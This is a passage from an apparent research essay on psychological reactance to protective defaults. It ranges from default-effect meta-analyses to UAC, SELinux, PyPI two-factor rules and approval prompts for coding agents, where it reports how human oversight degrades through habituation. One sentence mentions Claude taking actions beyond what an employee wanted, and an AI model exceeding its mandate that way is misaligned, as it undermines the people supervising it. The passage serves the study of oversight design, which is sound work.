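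The experiment also didn't measure perceived threat. The magazine's advice contradicted the ratings in front of the students, so they may have checked the ratings again and become surer of their choice. Praise for the worse bar also seemed to make students more likely to choose the better one, and 87% did. Reactance could explain this, but so could the comparison, since the praise drew attention to a bar that was worse in both important respects.

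Fitzsimons and Lehmann reported three further experiments in the same paper, but no independent team seems to have published a replication. *Reducing Reactance Induced Backlash Responses to Recommendations* is a follow-up conference paper by Zemack-Rugar, Fitzsimons and Lehmann (2007).

Research on psychotherapy offers better evidence that pressure can affect more than questionnaire answers. *Adapting psychotherapy to patient reactance level* pooled 13 controlled studies with 1,208 patients and found that highly reactant patients benefited from less directive treatment, with a large effect of 0.79 standard deviations. But therapy involves a long relationship with another person, and a patient who does badly with a directive therapist might not react against a default setting.

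The evidence that defaults themselves provoke reactance is indirect. Schütze and colleagues found that, among people who took longer to decide, those higher in trait reactance were more likely to leave a default. Hedlin and Sunstein inferred reactance from low approval ratings. Neither experiment varied how threatened people felt while keeping the options and their costs the same. Some people very likely do leave defaults out of reactance, but researchers can't yet say how many.

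### How often defaults work in reverse

In *When and why defaults influence decisions* (2019), Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues pooled 58 comparisons of opt-out and opt-in defaults from 35 articles, with 73,675 participants. The average effect was 0.68 standard deviations. In the 38 comparisons with a yes-or-no outcome, making an option the default raised the share of people who ended up with it by about 27 percentage points.

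Of the 58 effects, 46 were significantly positive, ten were not significant in either direction, and two (about 3%) were significantly negative. The true share of negative effects may be higher, because small studies can miss small effects.

The spread of the results gives another estimate of how often defaults backfire. Jachimowicz and colleagues attribute about 98% of the variation to real differences between the comparisons, and their confidence interval implies that the true effects have a standard deviation of roughly 0.58. If those effects formed a bell curve centered on 0.68, about one in eight would be below zero. But the distribution may be skewed, with a few very large positive effects and hardly any reversals.

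Jachimowicz and colleagues found that defaults worked better when they seemed to convey a recommendation. The suspicion explanation would predict this, because people have to trust a recommendation to follow it. The researchers found no clear difference between choices with and without real financial consequences, or between choices that benefited the person choosing and those that benefited others. This gives some reassurance that results from donation experiments can apply to safety settings. But with 58 comparisons this varied, the researchers could easily have missed a moderate difference.

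None of the 58 comparisons tests a default against active choice, where its advantage can be much smaller. *The Limits of Defaults* (2021) describes a well-known organ donation experiment in which 82% of people agreed to donate when donation was the default, 42% when it wasn't, and 79% when they had to make an active choice. The default's advantage was 40 percentage points over the opposite default but only three over active choice, a difference that a few people defying the default could reverse.

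Other experiments suggest that active choice is usually less effective than that. In *Options to design more ethical and still successful default nudges*, Lemken (2021) reviewed 61 default studies, some of which tested the desired default, the opposite default and active choice. In those, switching from active choice to the desired default tended to change behaviour more than switching from the opposite default to active choice. Lemken didn't pool the results statistically and included only papers that used the language of nudging.

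The active choice groups also differed from the default groups in ways other than lacking a default. In a charity study in Indonesia, tourists with an active choice had to fill in a blank space, while those with a default saw a suggested donation of 10,000 rupiah. The suggested amount seems to have mattered more than whether tourists had to opt in or out of paying it.

### Whether journals hide the failures

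If researchers don't publish studies in which defaults backfire, meta-analyses will make backfires look rarer than they are. Jachimowicz and colleagues checked whether the results of small studies were lopsided, as they would be if researchers had left some unpublished. They estimated that eight studies with unusually large positive effects were missing, and adding these estimates raised the average effect from 0.68 to 0.80. They warn that such checks are unreliable when results vary this much.

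A larger meta-analysis covers nudges, which change how people encounter a choice without removing any options. *The effectiveness of nudging* (Mertens et al., 2022) pooled 447 effects from 212 publications and found an average effect of 0.43 standard deviations, with moderate publication bias. *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias* (Maier, Bartoš and colleagues, 2022) reanalysed the data with a correction for that bias, which reduced the average to 0.04.

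The correction reduced the average effect of all nudges that change the structure of a choice, not just defaults, from 0.58 to 0.12. The plausible range ran from 0 to 0.43, so Maier and colleagues call the evidence undecided. When they used only the most precise result from each study, the average for the same group was 0.23, and the data were about three times as likely if these nudges worked on average as if they didn't.

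Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) points out that 91% of the observed effects are positive, yet the corrected model assumes that true effects follow a bell curve centred near zero. With the standard deviation of 0.3 given for this model, about 45% of nudges would backfire, and researchers would have left most of these failures unpublished.

Replication Index offers another explanation, in which most nudges do very little, a few work well and hardly any backfire. That would also produce many small positive results and few negative ones. The published data fit both explanations, so they can't show how often nudges in general backfire.

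Later work hasn't resolved the dispute. *Emotion Beyond Bias* describes a synthesis of 14 meta-analyses that found an average effect of 0.27, which fell to about zero after a correction for small studies. It also reports that trials by two government nudge units improved outcomes by 1.4 percentage points, compared with 8.7 points in journal articles. That comparison excluded changes of default, so it doesn't show whether published results for defaults are inflated. In the German electricity trial, the green default raised take-up by about 62 percentage points, far too much for selective publication to explain.

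### The hidden costs of control

Falk and Kosfeld's *The Hidden Costs of Control* (2006) reports a famous experiment on whether restricting people makes them less cooperative. In the game, as described in Ploner and Ziegelmeyer's *The Hidden Costs of Control* (2007), an agent has 120 units of money and decides how many to give to a principal, who receives two for each unit given. Before the agent decides, the principal can impose a minimum.

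A minimum makes selfish agents give more, but some generous agents resent it and give less than they would have. It backfires only if the second effect is larger than the first. Suppose that three of ten agents would give nothing and the other seven would give 30 units each. A minimum of 10 gains 30 units from the selfish three. If the other seven resent the minimum and each cut their gift to 25, the principal loses 35 units from them and ends up 5 units worse off. If they cut it only to 27, the principal loses 21 units and ends up 9 units better off.

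Falk and Kosfeld found that the losses from control outweighed the gains. Ploner and Ziegelmeyer repeated the version with a medium minimum and called their replication unsuccessful. *Hidden costs of control* (Ziegelmeyer, Schmelz and Ploner, 2011) then reported four repetitions with 476 participants, using low and medium minimums. The results largely confirmed that control has hidden costs, but these were usually too small to cancel the benefits.

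FORRT's *The Hidden Costs of Control*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists the outcome as "mixed". The claim that some people resist control replicated better than the claim that control does more harm than good. The third and fourth claims about defaults differ in the same way.

Ziegelmeyer and colleagues also found a possible reason why the results differed. Participants' answers about their motivation in imagined jobs resembled those in the original study, but their behaviour in the game did not. When the researchers ran the game with another 228 people, who received the same flat fee whatever they did, the hidden costs did outweigh the benefits.

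This makes it more plausible that people also exaggerated their resistance in the two default experiments that found a backfire, which used imagined decisions. But the control experiments don't test defaults directly, because their compulsory minimum removed options and the money went to another player.

### A different backfire effect

Readers may know the word "backfire" from research on political misinformation. In *When Corrections Fail* (2010), Nyhan and Reifler gave students mock news articles, some with a correction. In one experiment, conservatives who read a correction saying that Iraq had no weapons of mass destruction became more likely to believe that it did.

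Wood and Porter looked for the same effect in *The Elusive Backfire Effect* (2019). They ran five experiments with more than 10,100 people and tested 52 issues, many politically divisive. They concluded that no correction triggered a backfire. People generally moved towards the facts, even when these were awkward for their side.

Wood and Porter's findings are not evidence against reactance to defaults, because this research concerns what people believe, while reactance concerns what they feel free to do. The usual explanation for the political effect is that people defend their existing views by thinking of counterarguments and end up more convinced, which can happen even when a correction threatens no freedom. A user can also believe that a safeguard prevents accidents and still switch it off because it feels imposed.

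The original effect was striking, but it appeared in one political group within a small student sample, where chance can produce large differences. Schütze and colleagues' finding about trait reactance also comes from a subgroup, so it needs a larger test before anyone relies on it.

### What a null result can exclude

Several experiments on defaults found no reactance, but a small experiment can miss a real effect. With *n* people in each of two groups, the smallest difference that an experiment has an 80% chance of detecting, in standard deviations, is approximately:

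*d* = (1.96 + 0.84) × √(2 / *n*)

With 300 people per group, the smallest standardized effect an experiment could reliably detect is about 0.23 (2.8 × 0.082), which corresponds to a rise in opt-outs from 13% to between 21% and 22%. If controlling wording raised opt-outs only from 13% to 18%, an experiment of this size would miss the effect about three times in five.

The same formula shows how many people an experiment needs to detect the effects estimated above:

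| Effect | Size in standard deviations | People needed per group |
|---|---|---|
| Controlling wording on anger | 0.43 | 85 |
| A default on perceived threat, compared with active choice | 0.13 | 930 |
| Controlling wording on persuasion, through anger | 0.10 | 1,570 |

Once the results are in, the confidence interval gives a better idea of which effect sizes they exclude. If two groups of 300 have exactly the same average, the 95% interval runs from −0.16 to 0.16 standard deviations. If the observed difference is 0.10, the result isn't statistically significant, but the interval reaches 0.26. A company should decide beforehand how large an increase in opt-outs would matter, then check whether the whole interval lies below it. To exclude a rise from 13% to 15%, it would need about 2,200 users per group even if it observed no difference.

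The small groups in the Mechanical Turk experiments also make a very angry minority hard to detect. If a default made 5% of users angrier by two standard deviations and left everyone else unaffected, average anger would rise by only 0.10 standard deviations. In the second experiment's default group of 179, that minority would have been about nine people, too few to stand out clearly as a separate cluster.

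## Whether software developers react more strongly than other people

Most of the evidence comes from students, online workers, drivers and patients. Software developers might be more likely to reject a protective default because they value control over their tools, see themselves as competent, can usually work out how to turn it off, and share workarounds in public.

Only control and competence are closely related to reactance. By Brehm's account, a developer who changes system settings every day has more freedom to lose than someone who never opens them. An expert is also more likely to find a warning written for beginners condescending. Developers could therefore show more state reactance to the same prompt even if their trait reactance were average.

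A safeguard can also be less useful to an expert. If a prompt mainly prevents beginners' mistakes, an expert may switch it off because it isn't worth the time, which would be rational neglect.

People are more likely to opt out of a safeguard if they can find the setting, whatever their motive. Suppose 10% of developers and 10% of other users want to turn a safeguard off. If 90% of those developers but only 30% of those other users can find the setting, 9% of all developers and 3% of all other users will opt out. Developers would opt out three times as often even though they felt no more reactance.

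Shared workarounds make it even easier to opt out of a protective default. Since 2023, pip, the standard installer for Python packages, has blocked users from installing packages into a copy of Python that the operating system manages, because those packages can break system tools. The error message for this rule, PEP 668, recommends a separate environment but also gives the option that overrides the block, `--break-system-packages`.

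The usual complaint was that commands that had worked for years now failed. Anyone can paste the override into a script or a forum answer, and many people may have copied it to make old instructions work again. A count of scripts that contain it would therefore measure how far the workaround had spread, but not how many people resented the rule.

### User Account Control in Windows

User Account Control (UAC), which Microsoft introduced in Windows Vista, asks the user to approve changes that affect the whole system, such as installing a program. Fathi, a Microsoft vice president, writes in *User Account Control* that 75% of machines had a single account with full administrator rights, excluding those in companies and in families with parental controls. Most owners were therefore used to changing anything they liked without a prompt, the situation in which Brehm's theory predicts reactance.

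Microsoft's *What Percentage of Consumers Have UAC Enabled on Windows Vista?* (2008) examined 9 million sessions from the last three months of 2007 and found that UAC was on in 88% of consumer sessions, up from 84%. It was checking a claim by the editor of the magazine Maximum PC that UAC was "so annoying that most users turn it off after mere moments".

The remaining 12% may understate how many people wanted to turn it off, because Fathi admits that the setting was hard to find. The figure also counts sessions, not people. If the data came from Microsoft's voluntary reporting programme, as many of its other figures did, users who distrusted the company may be missing. But these problems would have to be very large for the editor to be right about "most users".

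Fathi says "some power users" disabled UAC but doesn't give a number. The complaints he quotes are mostly about interruption and confusion. One user disliked continually having to confirm "what I just told the computer to do". That could be reactance or friction, as could the complaint about the fourteen prompts.

In Vista's first months, half of all sessions included at least one prompt, though this later fell to a third. Consumers with administrator accounts approved 89% of prompts in the original version and 91% after the first major update. In one laboratory study, only 13% of participants could give specific details about why they had seen a prompt, compared with 83% for a new design. Many people therefore seem to have approved prompts they didn't understand.

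Before releasing Windows 7, Microsoft compared two groups of ordinary users testing an early version. One group had Vista's setting, with a prompt for every system change. The other saw prompts only when a program tried to make a change, not when users changed Windows settings themselves. DeVaan's *Update on UAC* reports that people found the prompts irritating once they saw more than two in a session. About 15% of sessions with the old setting had more than two prompts, compared with 4% with the new one. Microsoft found no meaningful difference in malware infections between the groups.

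A threshold of two prompts suggests friction, but the experiment didn't vary the wording, so it can't rule out reactance. Microsoft made the quieter setting the default. It says in *User Account Control (UAC)* that it was focusing on "admin (aka developer) customers" who wanted control with fewer notifications.

The technically minded people who tested Windows 7 then protested because they wanted more protection. They had noticed that a program could turn UAC off without triggering a prompt, and they wanted Windows to show one before a person or program changed the setting. DeVaan reports that many of them planned to choose the strictest level themselves but thought "regular people" also needed to be more secure.

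DeVaan at first defended the design, but Microsoft's *UAC Feedback and Follow-Up* announced that changing the UAC level would require confirmation. Commenters on a Windows engineering blog are not a representative sample of developers, and some were surely not developers. Still, technical users would hardly have campaigned for another prompt if they simply hated prompts. People who value control over their computers may welcome a safeguard that stops other people's software from taking that control away.

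### Switching off SELinux

SELinux (Security-Enhanced Linux) limits what each program on a Linux computer may do, so an attacker who takes over one program can't easily reach the rest. Administrators have a reputation for disabling it as soon as it blocks something. The blog post *Seriously, stop disabling SELinux* introduced a website to shame them, "as a public service to SELinux cowards everywhere".

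People had good reason to switch off SELinux in its early days. Morris (2008), in *Have You Driven an SELinux Lately?*, explains that when the Linux distribution Fedora first included full support in May 2004, the rules were so strict that many applications failed unexpectedly. Six months later, Fedora restricted only critical programs and turned SELinux on by default. This moved the default closer to what users wanted, and later versions gradually covered more programs.

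Estimates of how many people disabled SELinux depend heavily on which machines they include. The figures below come from smolt, a program that collected information from Fedora users' computers.

| Machines counted | SELinux on |
|---|---|
| All machines, February 2008 | 46.7% |
| Fedora 8 only, February 2008 | 94% |
| All machines, July 2010 | 68.9% |
| Machines with a known setting, July 2010 | About 85% |

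One Fedora user took the first figure to mean that more people disliked SELinux than liked it. Morris replied in *SELinux smolt stats* (2008) with the figure for Fedora 8, whose machines had reported their SELinux setting from the start. He later explained in *Fedora (again) forces me to disable SELinux* (2008) that the total counted machines as disabled if they had reported no setting.

The 94% figure shows that few of these users had fully disabled SELinux, but not how many were getting its protection. Morris pointed out that "enabled" didn't necessarily mean SELinux was blocking anything, since it can run in a mode that only records violations. *SELinux smolt stats* (Nemoy, 2008), by another contributor, put smolt's coverage at only about 10% of Fedora use.

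Two years later, a developer on a Fedora mailing list wrote that "Nobody I know enables SELinux" and guessed that many experienced users disabled it. Sundaram (2010), in *Developers of packages please pay attention to selinux labeling*, replied that SELinux was enabled on 68.9% of machines. Gaudreault (2010) added that smolt listed another 18.7% as unknown, which leaves about 12% of machines with SELinux known to be off.

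Both the developer and the survey could be right, because his acquaintances were probably more experienced than the average Fedora user. If so, experienced developers did opt out more often. But the reason he gave was the hundreds of errors SELinux produced, which is friction rather than reactance.

Others who defended switching off SELinux gave similar reasons. Ctrl.blog's *SELinux is unmanageable; just turn it off* objects that people have to interrupt their work and spend a week learning new tools. Usability research supports the complaint. *Sandboxing Adoption in Open Source Ecosystems* (2024) cites a study by Schreuders and colleagues that found many usability problems in SELinux and a similar system, AppArmor. *Playing in the Sandbox* (2025) mentions research that identified complex rules as an obstacle and recommended better documentation and automation.

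### Two-factor authentication for publishing code

In July 2022 the Python Package Index (PyPI), the main public repository of Python code, announced that maintainers of "critical" projects, the top 1% by downloads, would need two-factor authentication to publish new releases. Vumetric's *PyPI mandates 2FA for critical projects, developer pushes back* (2022) reports 3,818 such projects and 8,218 user accounts. Unlike UAC, this requirement could not be turned off, so it should have provoked more reactance than a default.

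Markus Unterwaditzer maintained atomicwrites, one of the packages PyPI labeled "critical". He deleted the project after PyPI emailed to congratulate him on the new status. Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2022) describes deleting the package and uploading a new version as a workaround, since PyPI didn't let maintainers refuse the label. The popular testing tool pytest depended on atomicwrites, so the deletion threatened to break many other people's automated tests. PyPI restored the project at his request.

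The maintainer of python-atomicwrites first wrote in the package's description that PyPI wanted two-factor authentication "just because I maintain this package". In the replacement text, from *better? wording*, he blamed both the requirement and "the mess resulting from a stunt of mine" for his decision to stop maintaining the package.

Reactance explains the deletion better than friction does. PyPI was offering maintainers free security keys, and setting one up would probably have taken less effort than dealing with the consequences of the deletion. But the maintainer may also have thought it unfair to ask volunteers for extra work, and people can object to unfairness without feeling less free.

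Armin Ronacher, who had also created a critical package, stated the case against the requirement most clearly. In *Congratulations*, Ronacher (2022) called two-factor authentication sensible but described a "visceral reaction" to the email. He objected that once a project became popular, PyPI would claim some control over it. He also worried that further steps might follow, such as compulsory signing of releases or PyPI taking over projects whose authors didn't respond.

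Ronacher's worry resembles the situation in Sensenig and Brehm's experiment, where students moved furthest from their own position when they expected more orders. He accepted the safeguard itself, so his objection is hard to explain by effort or a preference for weaker security. Distrust of PyPI's future plans could still explain part of it.

James Bennett, a long-time contributor to the Python project Django, disagreed in *Yes, I have opinions on your open source contributions* (2022). He argued that nobody had shown why the stricter rules Ronacher imagined were likely, and pointed out that an attacker who takes over a maintainer's account can harm everyone who installs the package. Herley's point about who suffers the harm applies here, because the precaution mainly protects people other than the maintainer.

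Some maintainers disliked the "critical" label more than two-factor authentication itself. In *A defunct project of mine has been categorized as "critical"*, a user named skip, who already used two-factor authentication, asked how to remove the label from an abandoned project. Another participant was happy to use two-factor authentication but feared that someone who maintained an important project alone might give up.

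In May 2023, PyPI described reactions to the requirement ranging from applause to people deciding to distribute their code elsewhere, and announced that it would extend the requirement to every project maintainer despite the protest (PyPI, 2023). The requirement covered all users from 1 January 2024 (PyPI, 2024).

Before the dispute, over 28,000 accounts had used two-factor authentication voluntarily. By August 2024, more than 140,000 were using it, including about 80% of users who had logged in since January, according to PyPI's *Safety & Security Engineer* (2024). The other 20% couldn't publish or manage anything until they enrolled. Some may have been refusing to enroll, but others may have had nothing to publish.

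Many users went beyond PyPI's minimum requirement for two-factor authentication, which codes from an authenticator app were enough to meet. PyPI (2025) reports that over 52% of active users had a phishing-resistant form, such as a security key. Convenience may have been part of the reason, because PyPI had by then added an email check to some logins that used app codes.

GitHub, the largest site for sharing and developing code, phased in a similar requirement from March 2023. TechTarget's *PyPI phishing renews call for mandatory 2FA, package signing* reports that some developers objected to the PyPI and GitHub plans because they expected to lose productivity, a complaint about friction.

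Nearly 95% of the contributors whom GitHub told to enrol in two-factor authentication in 2023 did so, according to GitHub's *Securing millions of developers through 2FA* (2024). Related support requests fell by a third even as more people used it. GitHub credits this to its preparation, which included research with users, new ways to log in and a check 28 days after setup that helped people fix mistakes.

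These figures show that the requirements didn't backfire, but they don't measure how people felt. A developer who needs GitHub for work may enrol and still resent the requirement. Both sites' figures also leave out people who moved their code elsewhere, who should be included in a count of the protection lost.

### When the vendor also benefits

Google's plan to verify Android developers combines protection with control over a market. In August 2025, Google announced that certified Android devices would block apps from developers who had not verified their identity with the company, including apps from outside its store. The rule was to start in Brazil, Indonesia, Singapore and Thailand in September 2026. Google said this would make it harder for criminals to spread harmful apps. F-Droid, an independent store for open-source apps, objected that developers would need Google's permission to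 reach users even if they didn't use Google's store.

In November 2025 Google responded by promising a way for experienced users to install unverified apps after a series of warnings. This restored an option for users, but developers who wanted to avoid both verification and warnings still had no way to do so. Their objections may reflect reactance, a wish for privacy or suspicion of a company that competes with other app stores. A high registration rate would not show whether developers felt reactance, since they have to register to reach most Android users easily.

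Developers can object just as firmly to a default that isn't meant to protect them. In February 2023 Russ Cox, who led the Go programming language team at Google, proposed that Go's tools send usage statistics to Google unless developers opted out. The statistics would help Google improve the tools, but sharing them wouldn't protect individual developers. Many developers objected on privacy grounds, and Cox soon changed the proposal so that the tools would send data only with their consent. The version of Go released in August 2024 works that way.

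Suspicion and a preference for privacy can explain the Go dispute without reactance. Some of the anger at protective defaults may have little to do with protection if developers mainly object to a vendor choosing for them.

### Measured evidence

In 2015 Paul Lowry and Gregory Moody surveyed 320 professionals in various industries about a memo announcing a new security policy. The results supported their model, in which an organisation's controls encourage employees to comply and reactance discourages them. This makes it plausible that reactance weakens security rules at work. But the study measured intentions and didn't compare developers with other employees.

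A 2018 experiment gives some reason to doubt that developers routinely defy advice. Peter Gorski and colleagues gave 53 participants programming tasks that involved encryption. Some used a version of the software that displayed a warning when their code was insecure and, where possible, suggested a fix. Of those who received this advice, 73% corrected their code. However, the advice saved them work, whereas an approval prompt adds work. The experiment also didn't measure reactance or test a safeguard that was on by default.

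Testing whether developers are more reactant by temperament would require giving the same trait scale to developers and to people of similar age, sex and education in other jobs. By the formula given earlier, about 390 people per group would be enough to detect a difference of 0.2 standard deviations. Neither the public disputes nor these two studies provide that comparison, so they don't show whether developers have higher trait reactance.

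Even a clear difference in trait scores wouldn't show that protective defaults are more likely to backfire with developers. To find out, a company would need to test neutral and controlling wording on both developers and other users, with an off switch that everyone can find. Suppose controlling wording raised opt-outs from 13% to 15% among other users and from 13% to 17% among developers. Detecting the extra two-point rise among developers would take about 9,700 people for each combination of group and wording, or nearly 39,000 altogether.

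### Why loud protests mislead

Without such an experiment, the case for a developer effect depends heavily on public complaints, and people who are content with a setting rarely write about it. Suppose a safeguard has 100,000 users and 1% of them resent it. If one in ten of the resentful users posts about it, but only one in a thousand of the others does, the resentful users will write 100 posts and the others will write 99. Someone reading those posts would think that about half the users were angry.

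If resentful developers were twice as likely to post as other resentful users, a group of 100,000 developers would produce 200 angry posts instead of 100, even though the same share of them felt resentment. Some difference of this kind is likely, because developers have blogs, mailing lists and public bug trackers where a complaint can reach the people responsible.

One person's protest can also do a lot of damage without being typical. If a hundred of the 8,218 PyPI accounts had belonged to people as angry as Unterwaditzer, they would have made up only 1.2% of the total, but each could have broken software that many others used. A company should therefore plan for such people even if they are rare, but it can't estimate their number from the damage they cause.

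Public complaints also miss some reactance, since a developer who quietly adds an override to a configuration file may feel as much of it as one who writes an angry post. The UAC and SELinux counts are better evidence because they include people who never complained. Most users appear to have kept those two safeguards at least nominally on, but the counts don't identify developers. Ronacher's and Unterwaditzer's reactions make it credible that some developers feel strong reactance, while the reasons most often given for disabling SELinux suggest that many others just want their programs to work.

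## What developers do when a coding agent asks for approval

Usage logs show that users of coding agents approve nearly every request, and that a sizeable minority turn the requests off. Friction and habituation can explain most of this. Reactance may contribute too, but nobody seems to have measured it in people answering these prompts.

### Approvals, refusals and opt-outs

Claude Code users accepted 93% of approval prompts, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026). By August, Anthropic put the figure at 97%. In *Introducing “Approve for me” in Kiro*, Giri and Raina (2026) found similar behavior among users of Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, during one week of interactive command-line sessions.

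| | Claude Code | Kiro |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts approved | 93% in March, 97% in August | 97.1% |
| Plans rejected | 39% | Not reported |
| Interactive sessions that start with prompts switched off | 25% | 13.4% |

When users approve 97% of prompts, they answer about 33 for each one they refuse, compared with about 14 when they approve 93%. If each prompt takes ten seconds, users spend five and a half minutes per refusal, and some of the commands they refuse would have done no harm. Kiro asked before 15.8% of its actions, so out of 1,000 actions users saw about 158 prompts and refused about five.

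Anthropic doesn't explain why approvals rose. Users may have become less attentive, or Claude may have proposed fewer commands worth refusing. The mix of users answering prompts had probably changed too, because automatic review became available in March and some users presumably switched to it.

A high approval rate alone is weak evidence of habituation, but Anthropic also reports how often users reject the plans Claude presents before starting work. They rejected 39% of plans and only 3% of individual requests. This fits habituation, since plans are rarer and less repetitive. However, a plan also contains more to disagree with, and rejecting it may be the easiest way to ask for changes, so the gap doesn't reflect attention alone. It does suggest that many users are willing to be consulted when the question seems worth answering.

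Many users have turned off some of the prompts but kept the ask-first default for the rest. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that let Claude run certain shell commands without asking, and the share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. Anthropic adds that 5% allowed any shell command and another 43% allowed programs such as Python, which is nearly as broad because an agent can put almost anything in a Python script. It is unclear whether those are shares of all active users, in which case about 48% had in effect approved everything in advance, or only of those with rules, in which case about 24% had.

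Developers who set a rule to stop approval prompts for one kind of command seem to be reacting more to inconvenience than to a threat to their freedom. The rule stops the most frequent prompts and leaves the others in place, while someone who resented supervision could turn off all prompts with bypass mode. However, a rule is easier to set than bypass mode, so some resentful users may have chosen it for that reason. In all, 62% of users had either clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command or used bypass mode.

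The figures for bypass mode are based on sessions, so heavy users count for more. If people who use bypass mode each ran three times as many sessions as other users, they could account for 25% of sessions while making up only 10% of users.

Heavy users seem to approve less by hand. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* describes a usage study that Anthropic published in February 2026. New users let Claude Code run with no manual approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for users who had around 750 sessions.

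The same users also interrupted Claude more. The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a repost of Anthropic's text, reports that people with about 10 sessions interrupted in 5% of turns, while more experienced people did so in around 9%. The experienced users seem to have moved from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in when it went wrong. Part of the increase could also arise because a user who never sees an approval prompt has to interrupt to object.

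Reactance should make people turn approvals off soon after they notice the restriction. Some of the new users who did so may have been reacting this way, though others had probably used a similar agent before and knew what they wanted. The slow rise in auto-approval over hundreds of sessions fits friction better than reactance. It also fits growing trust, and Anthropic suggests that some users were adjusting the product to their preferences as they got to know it.

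A late opt-out doesn't rule out reactance, though, because newcomers may not yet feel they have the freedom to delegate. The curve may also partly reflect which users stay. People who dislike supervising an agent may quit long before their 750th session, leaving those who were comfortable with automatic approval from the start.

Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* reports that Claude now works nine times longer between interruptions than it did under the ask-first default. Interruptions that frequent would give even a user who found the prompts reasonable a strong motive to leave that default.

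When the programmer Simon Willison asked two Anthropic employees how the company runs Claude Code safely, they said almost everyone there uses automatic review. Automatic review is the default at Anthropic, so inertia may explain this just as well as a dislike of approval prompts.

### A dangerous command among ordinary ones

Approval rates can't show whether users would notice a harmful request. To find out, Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers through a research vendor and gave them coding work in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one approval prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Approving it had no effect, because only the text had changed.

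Of the 1,053 testers, 143 (13.6%) refused the command, with a margin of error of about two percentage points. Automatic review blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%), including 800 that the testers had approved. The testers refused six commands that the review had allowed.

Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session, but only about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts. That later rate is slightly higher than the 3% rate at which real Claude Code users refuse requests overall, and most of those requests are harmless.

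This is the best evidence of habituation to approval prompts, but each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the fall from 17% to 5% compares different people. Those who reached 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked quickly from the beginning. To rule this out, Anthropic would need to have chosen at random, in advance, when each tester would see the command, and counted everyone, including those who never reached it. Anthropic doesn't describe how it chose the timing. It also reports no decision times, which would show whether individual testers sped up.

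The low starting point needs another explanation. Early in the session, before they had seen many prompts, five out of six testers already approved the dangerous command. Some may not have understood it. Others may have reasoned that nothing in a test environment was worth protecting, which would be rational neglect. People working on their own code have more to lose, but they also have more reason to hurry, and nobody has told them they are taking part in an evaluation.

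Reactance could explain some of these approvals. A tester who resented the prompts might approve everything just to get rid of them, and the record would look the same as habituation. The experiment counted approvals but not attempts to switch the prompts off, and Anthropic doesn't report how the testers felt.

Anthropic also had an interest in the outcome, since it published the experiment in the announcement that made automatic review the default. Choosing different dangerous commands might have changed both percentages, but the gap is so wide that a moderately slanted selection is unlikely to explain all of it.

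A second comparison used real sessions from May and June 2026 that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged. A model graded each session for harm and how explicitly the user had requested that harm. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with automatic review. But users chose their own settings, and some may have kept manual approval for their riskiest work, so the experiment is stronger evidence that people were missing dangerous requests.

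Careful reviewers may do much better than the testers. In its March account, Anthropic reported that automatic review missed 17% when tested on 52 real actions in which Claude had gone further than an employee wanted. Anthropic conceded that switching to automatic review is "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully checks every action by hand.

### What developers say they do

Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners in the summer of 2026 and then surveyed 115 others, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Their answers varied more than the approval rates suggest.

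| Survey answer | Share of 107 |
|---|---|
| I read permission requests carefully | 47.7% |
| I skim them | 33.6% |
| I have become less careful over time | 33.6% |
| I refuse blanket permission and prefer to be asked each time | 22.4% |
| I approve by default | 20.6% |

The third answer comes close to describing habituation. One interviewee said they had worried about permissions at first, but the requests kept looking alike and "after that, I stopped caring". People are poor judges of their own attention, so the true share may be higher than a third.

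Despite habituation, 76.6% of respondents said they look more closely when an agent wants to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 63.6% said they do so when a request is unexpected. The testers' results are a reason to doubt how well this extra scrutiny works in practice.

Nearly a quarter of respondents wanted the agent to keep asking, slightly more than the share who approved by default. An ask-first setting is unlikely to provoke people who already prefer it. The sample was small and came from professional contacts and online communities, and the true share among developers could easily be ten percentage points higher or lower.

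In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) asked 203 developers who use coding agents how often they approved seven kinds of action without close review. Of these developers, 64% said they did so often or very often for at least one kind. For individual kinds, the share ranged from 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet or other connected services.

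Developers who carefully reviewed most of the agent's code were not clearly more careful about its actions. Of that group, 61% often approved at least one kind of action without close review, compared with 67% of the others. Careful code reviewers may do this partly because code stays available for later inspection, while a prompt stops the work until someone answers it.

The most surprising result concerns people who knew the risks. Among developers aware of at least one security or privacy incident or concerning practice involving agents, 70% often approved some actions without close review. Among those who knew of none, it was 43%. The gap persisted after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, with the odds still about 2.8 times as high. (The plausible range was wide, from 1.3 to 5.8.)

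The survey measured neither anger nor perceived threat, so it offers no direct evidence of reactance. Warnings about agents might feel like pressure and lead developers who hear more of them to pay less attention in defiance, but there are simpler explanations. The question about awareness also covered bad practices, such as passwords written into the code, and developers who approve everything may see more of those firsthand. Others may know a lot about agents because they use them for ambitious work, and so see far more prompts than the adjustment could capture.

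Rational neglect does not easily explain another of the survey's findings. The 65 developers who worked on systems where a failure could cause physical, medical or operational harm should have had more reason to read prompts, but they reported approving without close review more often than other developers for six of the seven kinds of action. Perhaps their employers rely on later checks, or these developers use agents more heavily.

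Wu and colleagues also compared how much autonomy developers gave agents across 11 activities, such as testing and planning. Differences between developers accounted for about 28% of the variation, and differences between activities for only 2%. Trait reactance could lead some developers to grant more autonomy than others, but so could experience, employers' rules and tolerance for risk.

When asked where they wanted an agent to stop and check with them, 65% of developers chose changes to critical, production or security-sensitive code, and 57% chose ambiguous instructions. One respondent wanted to set precise limits "without having to supervise every action". These answers suggest that a default that asks about every shell command is too far from what developers prefer, because it interrupts them too often and in the wrong places.

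### People who write their own rules

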